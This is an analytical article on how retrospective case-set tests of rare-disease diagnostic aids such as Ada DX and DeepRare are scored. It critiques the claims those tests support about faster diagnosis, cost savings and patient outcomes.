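# What Retrospective Tests of Diagnostic Aids Show About Speed of Diagnosis and Patient Outcomes

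## Diagnostic aids, retrospective case sets and the measures used

A diagnostic aid is software that suggests possible diagnoses or next steps to a clinician or a patient. The user enters symptoms, examination findings and sometimes laboratory results, and the software returns a list of diseases that could explain them. Some aids are for doctors, such as DXplain and Isabel, which cover medicine in general, and FindZebra and Phenomizer, which specialise in rare diseases. Others, called symptom checkers, are for the public. A person answers questions about their complaints and receives a list of possible conditions, advice on where to seek care, or both. People now also describe their symptoms to general-purpose chatbots, which makes these chatbots diagnostic aids even if their makers did not intend it.

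Developers build these programs in two main ways. In a knowledge-based system, experts write down which findings go with which disease, and the software compares the patient with those descriptions. In a data-driven system, the program learns these patterns from many past cases. Faviez, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, reviewed 68 studies and found that 57% used expert knowledge and about two thirds used machine learning, so a fair number used both.

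The case for diagnostic aids looks strongest in rare diseases. There are about 7,000 of these, affecting some 350 million people, and no family doctor can know them all. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, cite an average wait of six years between the first symptoms and an accurate diagnosis, during which the patient sees more than seven doctors. Doctors also tend to stop looking once they have a diagnosis that seems to fit, an error known as premature closure. A program that suggested the right disease at an early visit might shorten the wait, and the patient might be better off for it. The usual way of testing diagnostic aids mostly addresses whether they could speed up diagnosis, rather than whether patients would benefit.

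### Why developers test on finished cases

Developers usually test a diagnostic aid retrospectively, by running it on finished cases whose diagnosis they know. A prospective study enrols patients before anyone knows their diagnosis and follows them forward. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) point out in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers use both words loosely. They themselves call a study prospective if the researchers planned the data collection before the patients had their tests, and retrospective if they planned it afterwards. Researchers can decide in advance what to ask every patient in a prospective study, but in a retrospective one they have to rely on what doctors wrote down. Retrospective studies therefore often miss eligible patients and have gaps in the data, although old records can sometimes give a truer picture of everyday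 practice.

Testing a diagnostic aid on finished cases is cheap, because the clinic has already done the examinations and paid for the tests. It is also harmless, because the treatment decisions have already been made and a wrong suggestion cannot mislead anyone.

A third reason applies to rare diseases, for which finding enough patients can require a very large study. If a disease affects 1 person in 2,000, a common threshold for calling a disease rare, researchers would need to enroll about 200,000 people from the general population to find 100 patients. Enrolling only people with suggestive symptoms would reduce that number, but a standard accuracy study would still have to be very large. Holtman and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe this difficulty for low-prevalence conditions generally. A specialist clinic may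 already have 100 patients in its files. Even so, the case sets are often small. Faviez and colleagues' review covers studies with fewer than 20 patients as well as studies with more than 1,000, and some developers of tools for the whole range of rare diseases created simulated patients to test on.

### How researchers score a retrospective test

Developers score a diagnostic aid by running it on a collection of patients called a case set. A set drawn from a clinic's files contains patients who were eventually diagnosed, but leaves out those who are still undiagnosed or who died before getting a diagnosis. The patients left out may well be the ones for whom an aid would matter most.

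Each case then needs a reference diagnosis, which the scorers treat as correct. It comes from a reference standard, which *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. The paper reserves the term "gold standard" for a method free of error, and few methods are. If the clinic got the diagnosis wrong and the aid got it right, the aid loses a point. The scorers also need a rule for near misses, such as whether "inflammation of the blood vessels" counts when the reference diagnosis is one particular type of it.

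Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is the aid's first suggestion, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first five. Top-5 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy and is often much higher, but a doctor has to read more suggestions, and if the patient has one disease, at least four of the five are wrong.

Two further measures concern time. Time to diagnosis is the interval from the first documented symptom to the clinical diagnosis. Time advantage is the interval from the aid's first correct suggestion to the clinical diagnosis. To measure it, researchers enter the record into the aid visit by visit, including only what doctors knew at each point. For example, if a patient's file first mentions joint pain in January 2015 and doctors diagnose a rare inflammatory disease in January 2017, the time to diagnosis is 24 months. If the aid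 first names the disease when researchers enter the notes of a visit in March 2016, the time advantage is ten months.

A time advantage such as these ten months is the most that the aid's suggestion could have saved. The suggestion is a suspicion, one entry on a list, whereas the doctors' date marks a diagnosis they were prepared to commit to. The doctors may have had the same suspicion in March 2016 and spent the ten months on referrals and tests. Or the disease may not have developed far enough for anyone to confirm it, a possibility that Ronicke and colleagues raise about their own study of Ada DX, a research prototype for doctors from the company Ada Health. The time advantage also exists only for patients whose disease the aid names at some point, so an average time advantage leaves out the patients whose disease it missed.

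### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Top-1 and top-5 accuracy measure how an aid performs on people who have the disease in question, but not how often it would suggest that disease in people who have something else. Researchers use other measures to cover both groups. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the aid flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is the figure that matters to a doctor looking at an alarm.

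Positive predictive value falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if the aid itself stays exactly the same. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic, 10 of them have the disease, and the aid has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the patient | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Aid does not flag the patient | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

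The aid catches 9 of the 10 patients, but it also flags 99 people who do not have the disease. Of 108 alarms, 9 are right, or about 8%. The general formula, with p for the share of patients who have the disease, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

On a test set of 500 patients with the disease and 500 without, the same aid raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. The software is the same as in the clinic, but a much larger share of the test patients have the disease. For even half its alarms to be right in the clinic, the aid would need a specificity of about 99%.

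How much a false alarm matters depends on what it leads to. Ronicke and colleagues argue that false suggestions are not necessarily a problem in a reminder system, which is reasonable because a doctor can dismiss a line on a list in seconds. A false alarm that sends the patient for a biopsy is more serious.

A case set made up only of confirmed patients cannot show how often an aid flags people wrongly, because everyone in it has the disease. Researchers can add a separate group of people without the disease, as Chris Hyde's group did in a study of hearing tests for children starting school, because hearing loss was too rare for any other design. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) explain in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that the confirmed cases then give the sensitivity and the others give the specificity, but that calculating the predictive value also requires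 the frequency of the disease, p in the formula, from another source.

The two-group design also overstates a test's accuracy. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, the patients in such studies tend to be the sickest and the controls the healthiest, which raises both sensitivity and specificity. Clinics also see many people in between, with mild disease or a different illness that looks similar. Bossuyt and colleagues make the more general point that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, how patients present and the tests they have already had, so a figure from a specialist hospital may not hold in a family doctor's surgery.

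### From a correct answer to a better outcome

Suppose that an aid is accurate, and that its accuracy does hold in the surgery. For a correct answer to help a patient, all of the following still has to happen:

1. Someone uses the aid. A doctor who suspects nothing unusual has little reason to open a program for unusual diseases.
2. The user enters the right facts. The output depends on what the doctor has asked, examined and tested, or on what the patient thinks worth mentioning.
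3. The aid answers correctly, with the disease high enough on the list for the user to notice it.
4. The user reads the answer and believes it, although the wrong suggestions around it may look just as plausible.
5. The user acts on it. A doctor orders a test or refers the patient. A patient makes an appointment.
6. A test confirms the disease.
7. Treatment starts earlier than it would have done.
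8. The patient does better. This requires a treatment that works, and one that works better when it starts sooner.

Losses add up quickly over a sequence like this. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeded nine times in ten once the earlier ones had succeeded. Then 43 of every 100 patients would get to the end, and software that always answered correctly would raise that number to 48. In general, better accuracy helps little when several other steps are weak.

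Trials of ordinary medical tests show that better or faster results do not always change treatment. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of PET scanning before lung cancer surgery. The scans identified patients whose cancer had spread too far for an operation to help, but just as many patients had their chests opened because surgeons still wanted to confirm the findings with the standard operative procedure. In another trial, a fast laboratory test could tell viral from bacterial chest infections, but treatment started no sooner because doctors were unwilling to rely on it alone and waited for the slower result. Neither trial involved a diagnostic aid, but surgeons probably give a program's suggestion less weight than a scan.

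Faster diagnosis does sometimes improve outcomes. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues also report a trial in patients who had caught pneumonia on a ventilator. Doctors using a rapid test learned 2.8 days earlier on average which antibiotics would work, and their patients spent fewer days with fever and fewer days on the ventilator. An effective treatment was available, and the doctors were ready to change treatment as soon as the result came in. Many rare diseases have no effective treatment. An earlier diagnosis can still end years of uncertainty, which patients may value highly, but it can also cause distress when doctors have nothing to offer them.

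Successes like the pneumonia trial are in the minority. In a *systematic survey of randomized trials* of diagnostic tests, only 12 of 103 had statistically significant results on outcomes that matter to patients, and only one of the 41 that reported deaths showed a significant difference in them. Part of the explanation is size. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues note that a trial of a test often has to be several orders of magnitude larger than a trial of a treatment to detect a difference in patients' health, so many of these trials could have missed a real benefit.

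### Fryback and Thornbury's six levels

The standard account of this sequence comes from radiology. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, sorted studies of medical imaging into six levels, from image quality up to the costs and benefits for society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted the levels to AI software, and their version fits diagnostic aids reasonably well.

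| Level | What researchers measure for software | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Reproducibility, error rate | None directly |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity of the software alone | The aid answers correctly |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Doctors' judgement with and without the software | The user reads and believes the answer |
| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Changes in treatment or follow-up tests | The user acts, a test confirms, treatment starts earlier |
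| 5. Patient outcome | Quality of life, illness, survival | The patient does better |
| 6. Societal efficacy | Costs, and costs per year of healthy life gained | Beyond the individual patient |

Fryback and Thornbury's framework fits diagnostic aids imperfectly at the start. A radiology department decides to take a scan and a machine produces it, so they had little reason to consider whether anyone would use the test or enter the right facts. People may not use a diagnostic aid, or may enter the wrong facts, especially if they are patients.

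Fryback and Thornbury held that success at a lower level does not guarantee success at the higher ones. This is uncontroversial, and the trials of PET scans and chest infections illustrate it. They also held that success at each lower level is logically necessary for success at the higher ones, which is too strong. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues point out that a test can improve patients' health without being more accurate than the old one, for example by being faster or doing less harm directly. A diagnostic aid that names the wrong disease might likewise help if the disease belongs to the right specialty and the patient therefore reaches the right specialist.

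The levels are nevertheless widely used. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on tests for infectious diseases, the agency that runs the US Medicare programme uses them, among other frameworks, to decide which tests to pay for. They also show how far research tends to go. Antonissen and colleagues looked at 173 AI products for radiology on sale in Europe in 2023 and found no peer-reviewed evidence for about a third of them. Of the 421 papers in that analysis, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy, about 24% addressed level 3 or above, and 16% were prospective.

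A retrospective test of a diagnostic aid belongs at level 2. Researchers calculate time advantage by comparing the software's output with a date in an old file, and no doctor thought or did anything differently. The test can still seem to belong at a higher level, because a figure in months sounds like a benefit to a patient. For any such test, readers need to establish which of the eight steps the researchers observed and which they assumed.

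## The Ada DX study of 93 rare-disease patients

Ronicke and colleagues tested Ada DX on the records of patients from an outpatient clinic at Hannover Medical School in Germany. The clinic specialises in rare inflammatory diseases that can affect several organs at once, such as granulomatosis with polyangiitis, in which inflamed blood vessels damage the lungs and kidneys. Nobody had yet tested whether a diagnostic aid could speed up the diagnosis of rare diseases, so the researchers set out to estimate how many months an early suggestion from Ada DX might have saved. Ada Health, the company that makes Ada DX, employed two of the six authors, and a third held shares in it.

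### How the researchers chose the patients

The researchers sampled 113 patients and excluded 20. Ten of those had records that covered too little of the period before diagnosis, four had no confirmed diagnosis, four had no record of the visit at which they were diagnosed, one had a main disease that was not rare, and one had not given consent. The remaining 93 patients, 58 women and 35 men, had 42 different diagnoses among them, and 12 had more than one.

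The median time to diagnosis was 17 months. A quarter of the patients had waited at least 65 months, and one had waited almost 32 years. One table in the paper labels the 17 months a mean, but this must be a mistake, because these figures imply a mean of at least about 21 months.

The waits are long partly because the head of the clinic gave priority to patients who seemed to have waited unusually long for a diagnosis, given their particular disease, though no fixed threshold was applied. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether an aid could help the patients who most need it, but it also gives the aid more time to save than it would have with the clinic's ordinary patients.

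The researchers also excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. This probably raised the aid's accuracy, since diseases that specialists can confidently confirm tend to look more typical. Favoring patients who had waited a long time for a diagnosis may have lowered it, since some of them presumably waited because their symptoms were confusing, and confusing symptoms are hard for software too.

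Like any set drawn from a clinic's files, the study's sample leaves out patients without a diagnosis, and there may be a great many of them. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* cites a UK estimate that half of all rare-disease patients never get a diagnosis.

### Entering the records one visit at a time

For each patient, the researchers collected the official dated documents, including discharge letters, referral notes and laboratory reports. They identified the first visit with a symptom that could belong to the eventual diagnosis, and the visit when doctors made that diagnosis. Then they listed the findings from each visit in this period, about six visits per patient. A finding counted from the visit when a doctor recorded it and carried over to later visits unless another document contradicted it.

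This rule keeps the aid from getting clues that no doctor had written down at the time. Suppose a patient mentions in 2017 that her mouth ulcers started in 2014. Entering the ulcers under 2014 would give the aid such a clue. But the rule may also understate the aid's performance, because Ada DX suggests further symptoms to check. A doctor using it in 2014 might have asked about ulcers and learned of them then.

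Ada Health received the case summaries under pseudonyms, and one person entered them into the software, skipping anything that had no matching entry. A suggestion counted as correct only if it matched the confirmed diagnosis exactly. The head of the clinic decided doubtful cases. If a patient had several diagnoses, the aid had to suggest all of them.

### The fit list and the probability list

Ada DX is a knowledge-based system. Doctors at the company had described all the common diseases and several hundred rare ones from the medical literature, and had added figures on how often each occurs. The software uses a patient's findings to rank diseases in two lists. The probability list takes into account how common each disease is, while the fit list uses only how well each disease matches the findings.

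The relation between the two follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a disease is proportional to two numbers multiplied together:

P(disease, given the findings) ∝ P(findings, given the disease) × P(disease)

The fit list roughly reflects how likely the patient's findings are in each disease, but not how common the disease is. Suppose a patient's findings are ten times as likely in a rare inflammation of the blood vessels as in ordinary arthritis, but arthritis is 1,000 times as common. A ranking by fit would put the rare disease first, although arthritis is still 100 times as likely and would come first in a ranking by probability.

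Ronicke and colleagues used the fit list to measure how early the aid suggested the correct disease, because they did not expect a rare disease to rank as most probable before specific test results came in. They used the probability list to measure accuracy at the diagnosis visit. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the paper's main figures come from two different rankings. A fit list also tends to suggest rare diseases for people who have common ones. The study cannot measure how often this happens, because all 93 patients had rare diseases, and the researchers' estimate of false alarms comes from Ada's own test cases.

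### How early Ada DX named the disease

The researchers called a suggestion early if it came more than one month before the diagnosis. These are the results from the fit list:

| | Disease among the first five | Disease in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Early suggestion | 50 of 93 (53.8%) | 35 of 93 (37.6%) |
| Correct at the first documented visit | 31 of 93 (33.3%) | 15 of 93 (16.1%) |
| Early suggestion that stayed correct at all later visits | 46 of 50 | 26 of 35 |
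| Median time advantage | 3 months | 1 month |

The most impressive result is that, using only the findings from the first visit, Ada DX included the correct rare disease among five suggestions for 31 of the 93 patients. However, five of the 93 had a time to diagnosis of zero months, so a few of the 31 may be patients whose doctors recognised the disease just as quickly.

An early suggestion counts in full towards the time advantage even if the aid later drops it. Ada DX ranked the right disease first at an early visit for 35 patients and later dropped it for 9 of them. A doctor who consulted the software only at a later visit could have missed the suggestion.

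At the visit where doctors made the diagnosis, the top entry on Ada DX's probability list was correct in 83 of 93 patients (89.25%). This is the highest accuracy in the paper but the least relevant to speed, because the record by then contained the findings that had convinced the doctors. Ronicke and colleagues acknowledge that these findings often revealed the diagnosis. The software was interpreting decisive evidence that others had already thought to look for. Seven of its ten failures involved patients with several diseases, and the other three involved atypical symptoms.

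### Why the median gain is 3 months and not 16

The median time to diagnosis was 17 months, and the median time to a correct top-5 suggestion was 1 month. A reader who subtracts one from the other gets 16 months, but the median time advantage was only 3. No one has made an arithmetical mistake. The difference between two medians is a different quantity from the median of the differences, as five invented patients show:

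| Patient | Months to diagnosis | Months to correct suggestion | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| E | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Median | 17 | 1 | 3 |

The middle value in the first column belongs to patient C, for whom the aid saved no time. The middle value in the second column belongs to patient B, whose doctors needed only four months. Subtracting one value from the other therefore compares how long patient C waited for a diagnosis with how long it took the aid to suggest one for patient B.

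The study's two medians also cover different groups. The 17-month median covers all 93 patients, while the 1-month median covers only those whose disease Ada DX had suggested by the time of diagnosis. The 1-month median leaves out the patients Ada DX missed, who would have the longest times to a correct suggestion.

The paper also gives the median advantage as "3 months or 50%", which needs care for the same reason. The researchers calculated the fraction of each patient's wait that remained after the suggestion, and the 50% is the median of those fractions. Half of the median wait would be eight and a half months, which is more than the median gain of 3 months.

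Two of the Hannover patients had Fabry disease, an inherited disorder. *Medical Expert Knowledge Meets AI to Enhance Symptom Checker Performance* cites figures from elsewhere for this disease, with a median of about 10.3 years from first signs to diagnosis and a mean of about 21.3 years from onset to the start of enzyme treatment. Because one is a median and the other a mean, the 11-year difference does not measure the usual delay between diagnosis and treatment.

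### A significance test that could only favour the aid

Ronicke and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences between the time to diagnosis and the time to a correct suggestion. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and then compares the total rank of the gains with the total rank of the losses. If the aid and the doctors were equally fast overall, the two totals would be about the same. The researchers found a highly significant difference, with a p-value below 0.001. (The paper words this the wrong way round and reports that the test "cannot reject the null hypothesis", although a p-value this small does reject it.)

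No patient could have counted as a loss for Ada DX, because the researchers stopped entering visits at the diagnosis. If Ada DX would have needed two more years to name the disease, the patient had no time to a correct suggestion. If it named the disease at the diagnosis visit, the difference was zero, and the test usually leaves out zeros, so only gains were left. An aid that was early in just six patients and missed the other 87 would therefore have produced a p-value of about 0.03, which counts as significant by the usual standard.

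The published test statistics confirm that every difference pointed the same way. When all n differences are gains, the formula for the test reduces to:

z = −√(1.5 × n × (n + 1) / (2n + 1))

For n = 59 this gives −6.68, and for n = 43 it gives −5.71, exactly the values in the paper for the top five and for first place. It follows that 59 patients gained at least some time by the top-five measure and 43 by the first-place measure, which the paper does not report. The researchers counted only 50 and 35 suggestions as early, presumably because the remaining patients gained exactly one month, which was too little to qualify.

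If patients whose disease the aid never named are counted as gaining nothing, these counts give a median gain for the whole group of two or three months from a top-5 suggestion. The median gain from a first-place suggestion is zero, because fewer than half of the patients (43 of 93) gained any time.

### Hindsight in data entry

The person who entered the findings was not blind to the diagnosis, and had to decide which findings from ordinary medical records to enter and how to express them in the software's terms. For example, if a note mentioned red, painful eyes, someone who knew that the patient had Behçet's disease, which often causes inflammation inside the eye, might enter that inflammation, while someone who didn't know might enter simple irritation or nothing.

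Hindsight could affect other choices too. The researchers recorded normal findings only if a doctor had discussed them in an assessment or if they helped to rule out other diseases, which takes judgement. They also had to pick the first visit with a symptom related to the disease, which they could do only because they knew the diagnosis. If they chose an early visit for vague tiredness, the measured time to diagnosis became longer, which left more time for the aid to suggest the disease before the doctors did.

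Using only written, dated documents limits this bias, but Ronicke and colleagues accept that some may remain. They explain that blinding was difficult because documents from the diagnosis visit often revealed the diagnosis, and without them the study could not have measured accuracy at that visit. This does not fully justify the lack of blinding, because one person could have entered the earlier visits without seeing the diagnosis, and a colleague could have added the last visit afterwards.

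Because only one person entered the data, the study also cannot show how much the results depend on the user. A busy family doctor would probably enter fewer findings than a researcher with the whole file and plenty of time. The researchers describe the manual work as significant.

### Adding diseases to the software during the test

When the study began, Ada DX had no models for some of the patients' diseases, so it could not suggest them. While the study was under way, the company's doctors added 12 disease models and missing findings that doctors use to confirm a diagnosis, and the researchers then updated the cases. Based on the paper's list of diagnoses, the new models covered up to 25 of the 93 patients, including five with antisynthetase syndrome, which attacks the muscles and lungs. If Ada DX got all 25 right only because of the new models, its accuracy at the diagnosis visit would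 have been 62% (58 of 93) without them, instead of 89%. The real drop would probably have been smaller, because the software may have got some of the 25 wrong even with the models.

Preparing a machine-learning system on its own test cases is a well-known way to get results that do not hold up on new cases. The Ada DX study had a milder form of this problem. The doctors wrote the new disease models from published literature, following the company's normal procedure, not from the patients' files. But they chose which diseases to add based on the patients in the test. As a result, the software covered every disease in the test, while in ordinary use it would lack most rare diseases.

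The additions also made the ranking easier, because Ada's doctors added the diseases these patients had but not the many other rare diseases that resemble them. Ronicke and colleagues warn that with a fuller knowledge base, the correct disease could rank lower at early visits because it would be ranked against more similar diseases. They expect less effect at the diagnosis visit, where specific test results rule out more of the alternatives.

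The researchers accepted all this because they wanted to estimate what the software could do in a field for which the company had prepared it, before a larger effort to cover rare diseases. They say explicitly that they were not validating its accuracy. The additions make sense for such an estimate, since the software cannot name a disease it does not contain. However, the researchers did not compare the software before and after the changes, so nobody can tell how much of its performance came from the preparation.

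The researchers also advise caution about the accuracy figures and warn against generalising from one clinic to all rare diseases. They recommend that later studies use a fixed version of the software, blind the people entering data, include a proper control group, and enrol patients prospectively at several centres. They conclude that the study cannot establish whether Ada DX shortens the time to diagnosis in practice.

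They close more hopefully, suggesting that such a tool could reduce delays and "improve patient outcomes", but the study contains no evidence on outcomes. Of the eight steps from using an aid to a healthier patient, it tested only whether the aid answered correctly, with an informed user and a prepared knowledge base. The first-visit results make it plausible that some records contained enough information to suspect the disease earlier, but they cannot show whether doctors already suspected it or would have acted on the suspicion.

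### DeepRare and other newer systems

Rare-disease software has changed considerably since 2019. DeepRare, developed mainly in Shanghai, uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to direct more than 40 specialised tools. These search the medical literature, look up similar past cases and analyse genetic data. DeepRare then produces a ranked list of diseases with references. In *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that DeepRare, given only symptoms and findings, ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases on average across seven public case sets. The next best system, a general-purpose language model, did so in 33%.

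The average gives each set equal weight, whether it contains 40 patients or 2,283. Pooling all 5,426 patients gives about 44%. DeepRare did best on collections of case reports, at about 73%, and worst on discharge notes from a Boston hospital, at 29%. The hospital notes are probably closer to what a doctor would have to work with.

One of the seven sets comes from the Ada DX study. *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included 88 of the Hannover patients in a collection for testing language models, which Zhao and colleagues reused. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57% of these patients and in the top five in 71%. PhenoBrain, an older specialised tool, did so in 22% and 42%.

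Ada DX's 89% is not directly comparable with DeepRare's result, because Ada DX's knowledge base had been prepared for these patients' diseases and DeepRare's had not. DeepRare may have had a different advantage, since the Hannover cases have been public since 2019 and its language model could have been trained on them. The collection records each patient as a single list of findings, about 19 on average, with no sequence of visits, so it can show whether a system names the disease but not how early.

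Overlap between the cases used for preparation and testing also affects DeepRare. The system consults a bank of past cases, from which the researchers removed exact duplicates of the test patients but not other patients with the same disease. Its top-1 accuracy was 58% on patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, but 37% on about 150 of them whose diseases did not appear in the bank. Some of this drop must come from harder cases, because the accuracy of the underlying language model on its own also fell, from 42% to 26%.

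Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five doctors who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 Xinhua patients, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64% of cases and the doctors did so in 55%. DeepRare included the right disease in its first five suggestions in 79% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. The doctors could use search engines, but they worked from the same list of standardised findings as the software and could not question or examine the patients. The researchers had started with 200 patients and removed those whose notes the doctors considered too thin for a reasonable attempt at diagnosis. Thin notes are common at early visits, when a suggestion could save the most time.

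Zhao and colleagues do not report time to diagnosis. They write that DeepRare's explanations reduce decision-making time, "as validated through expert clinical assessment", but in that assessment ten specialists checked whether the system's references were accurate and relevant. The references scored 95%, which does not measure speed. In a supplement, they add that hospitals have tested the system and become more efficient at diagnosis, but they give no data. A short BMJ blog post, *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), judged that DeepRare's clinical impact "remains to be proven".

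DeepRare is also mainly for patients who already suspect a rare disease, so it does little about the years before anyone suspects one. The researchers tested an additional module that separates rare diseases from common ones. In a test group where one person in five had a rare disease, 84% of the people it flagged had one. If only 1 in 100 patients at a family practice had an unrecognised rare disease, about 17% of the people it flagged would have one, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

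Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that older specialised software was still more accurate than language models, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues concluded. The two papers appeared within a week of each other in February 2026, so whether language models are better is still in dispute, even on accuracy alone.

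Two other projects from 2026 improve on parts of the Ada DX design. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) presents RaDaR, a relatively small language model. Like Ronicke and colleagues, its developers tested it on records that grow visit by visit, but they compared its suggestions with the point at which doctors first documented a suspicion. This is fairer than a comparison with the date of diagnosis, because the model's suggestions are also only suspicions. They also ran a randomised trial in which doctors used internet search either alone or with RaDaR. The trial tests whether doctors use the suggestions, but the evidence on timing still comes from past records.

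Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, dealt with hindsight by automating data entry. Their system screened the electronic records of 175,842 patients at a children's hospital, as they stood at the end of 2021, for children who might need genetic testing. Of the patients flagged by both a statistical model and a set of rules, 26.5% later had a documented genetic work-up, compared with 3.6% of a low-scoring comparison group. A genetic counsellor who did not know which group the patients came from also reviewed 15 flagged patients without a later work-up and judged that 12 should have been offered testing.

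Neither these studies nor the DeepRare paper measured time to diagnosis with the software in live use. In the RESCUE study, the alerts did not reach doctors while the children were waiting, so the study shows that 12 patients were missed, but not how much sooner an alert would have led to a diagnosis.

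## The cost study built on the same patients

Two years after the Ada DX study, three of its six authors joined a new team that estimated how much money earlier diagnosis could have saved. In *Health economic benefits through the use of diagnostic support systems*, Willmen, Völkel and colleagues (2021) calculated the cost of the examinations that the Hannover patients had gone through before their diagnosis, and how much of that cost had built up by the day Ada DX first named the disease. They concluded that only 51–68% of the costs would have arisen if doctors had used such a system early.

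### Fees up to the date of the suggestion

The team started with the same 93 patients and excluded 15 because of missing data. For the other 78, they listed each consultation, laboratory test and scan related to the disease, from the first symptoms to the diagnosis. They priced these items with the schedule of fixed fees for doctors' services under Germany's statutory health insurance. They used the January 2021 fees even for examinations from decades earlier, so the costs are comparable between patients but do not show what insurers actually paid.

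The total covers doctors' fees for diagnosis. It excludes travel, lost earnings, and the treatments and hospital stays that resulted from wrong diagnoses, so the full cost of a late diagnosis was probably a good deal higher. It also excludes the cost of the software. The researchers expect the savings to outweigh the costs of installation and training, but they did not estimate those costs.

For the scenario with Ada DX, the researchers took two dates per patient from the earlier study: when the correct disease first appeared in the top five of the fit list, and when it first ranked first. They added up the fees until each date. This analysis was possible for 76 patients. Ada DX eventually ranked the correct disease first in 68 of them, got it only into the top five in another five, and never suggested it in the other three. The researchers do not explain how they calculated fees for patients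 without a correct suggestion. If they left those patients out, the averages describe only the patients for whom the software worked.

They reported the results in three groups, according to how the patients had reached the clinic:

| Group | Patients | Average actual cost | Cost up to a top-5 suggestion | Cost up to a first-place suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search, then diagnosis by the Hannover expert | 54 | €8,756 | €4,439 (51%) | €5,851 (67%) |
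| Emergency, diagnosed by the expert | 8 | €8,195 | €2,788 (34%) | No figure in euros |
| Diagnosed by outside doctors | 16 | €8,001 | €2,393 (30%) | €4,106 (51%) |

The 51–68% in the paper's abstract refers to first-place suggestions. The paper gives 30–50% for top-5 suggestions, so the abstract has the more cautious of the two results. The 51–68% range is the spread between the averages of three groups, not a margin of error. One of those groups has only eight patients, and the 68% presumably comes from it. Costs also varied widely between patients. The median cost in the first group was €7,026, well below the mean, because a few very long, expensive searches raised the mean.

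The emergency group shows a problem with this way of counting. These patients had life-threatening disease, and the expert spent an average of €6,133 on each within a very short time. Willmen and colleagues suggest that their condition made rapid, extensive testing unavoidable. Yet the calculation treats everything spent after Ada DX first ranked the right disease in its top five, about €5,400 per patient, as money the tool could have saved. A doctor with a critically ill patient probably would not have cancelled the remaining tests because the right disease had appeared on a list of five.

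### Patients' incomes at the same dates

The clinic later applied the same method to earnings. Willmen, Völkel and colleagues (2024), in *The economic burden of diagnostic uncertainty on rare disease patients*, interviewed 71 of the 93 patients. The other 22 had died, could not be reached or declined. The interviewers went through a World Health Organization questionnaire on health and work four times with each patient, covering the first symptoms, the date when Ada DX first ranked the disease top, the actual diagnosis and the present.

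The patients' average net income was 5.32% lower at diagnosis than when their symptoms began, and 2.66% lower at the time of the first-place suggestion. The researchers infer that the software could have halved the loss. For incomes like those the patients reported at the interview, the difference is about €50 a month.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on costs. Patients had to recall their pay and rate their own work performance for periods that could be more than 20 years in the past, although the interviewers asked for documents. The study had no control group or significance tests. A smaller loss at an earlier date shows only that incomes fell as the search went on, not that a diagnosis would have stopped the fall. For 14 patients, income went down and stayed down after the correct diagnosis, and eight of them had retired.

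Income rose after diagnosis for 27 of the 71, which the researchers attribute mostly to treatment that let people work again. About a quarter of these patients got a pension because of the diagnosis. The researchers describe no adjustment for ordinary pay increases over the years, which may account for some of the rise. They write that the effect of an earlier diagnosis on income "cannot be proven" with a retrospective design.

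### Treating a suggestion as a diagnosis

Both studies assume that a doctor would have made the diagnosis on the day Ada DX first suggested it. The 2021 paper justifies this on the grounds that a correct suggestion leads to targeted tests, which lead to a rapid diagnosis. But the calculation leaves out both the tests and the time they take. Willmen and colleagues concede in their limitations section that a correct suggestion "does not mean that it will be diagnosed", and that savings may vary from doctor to doctor.

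People who repeat the result tend to leave out the caveat. Hirsch (2023), *Diagnostik seltener Erkrankungen mit KI-Unterstützung*, slides for a talk, states the 51–68% claim with an exclamation mark and doesn't mention the assumption. Martin Hirsch founded Ada Health and co-wrote the cost study.

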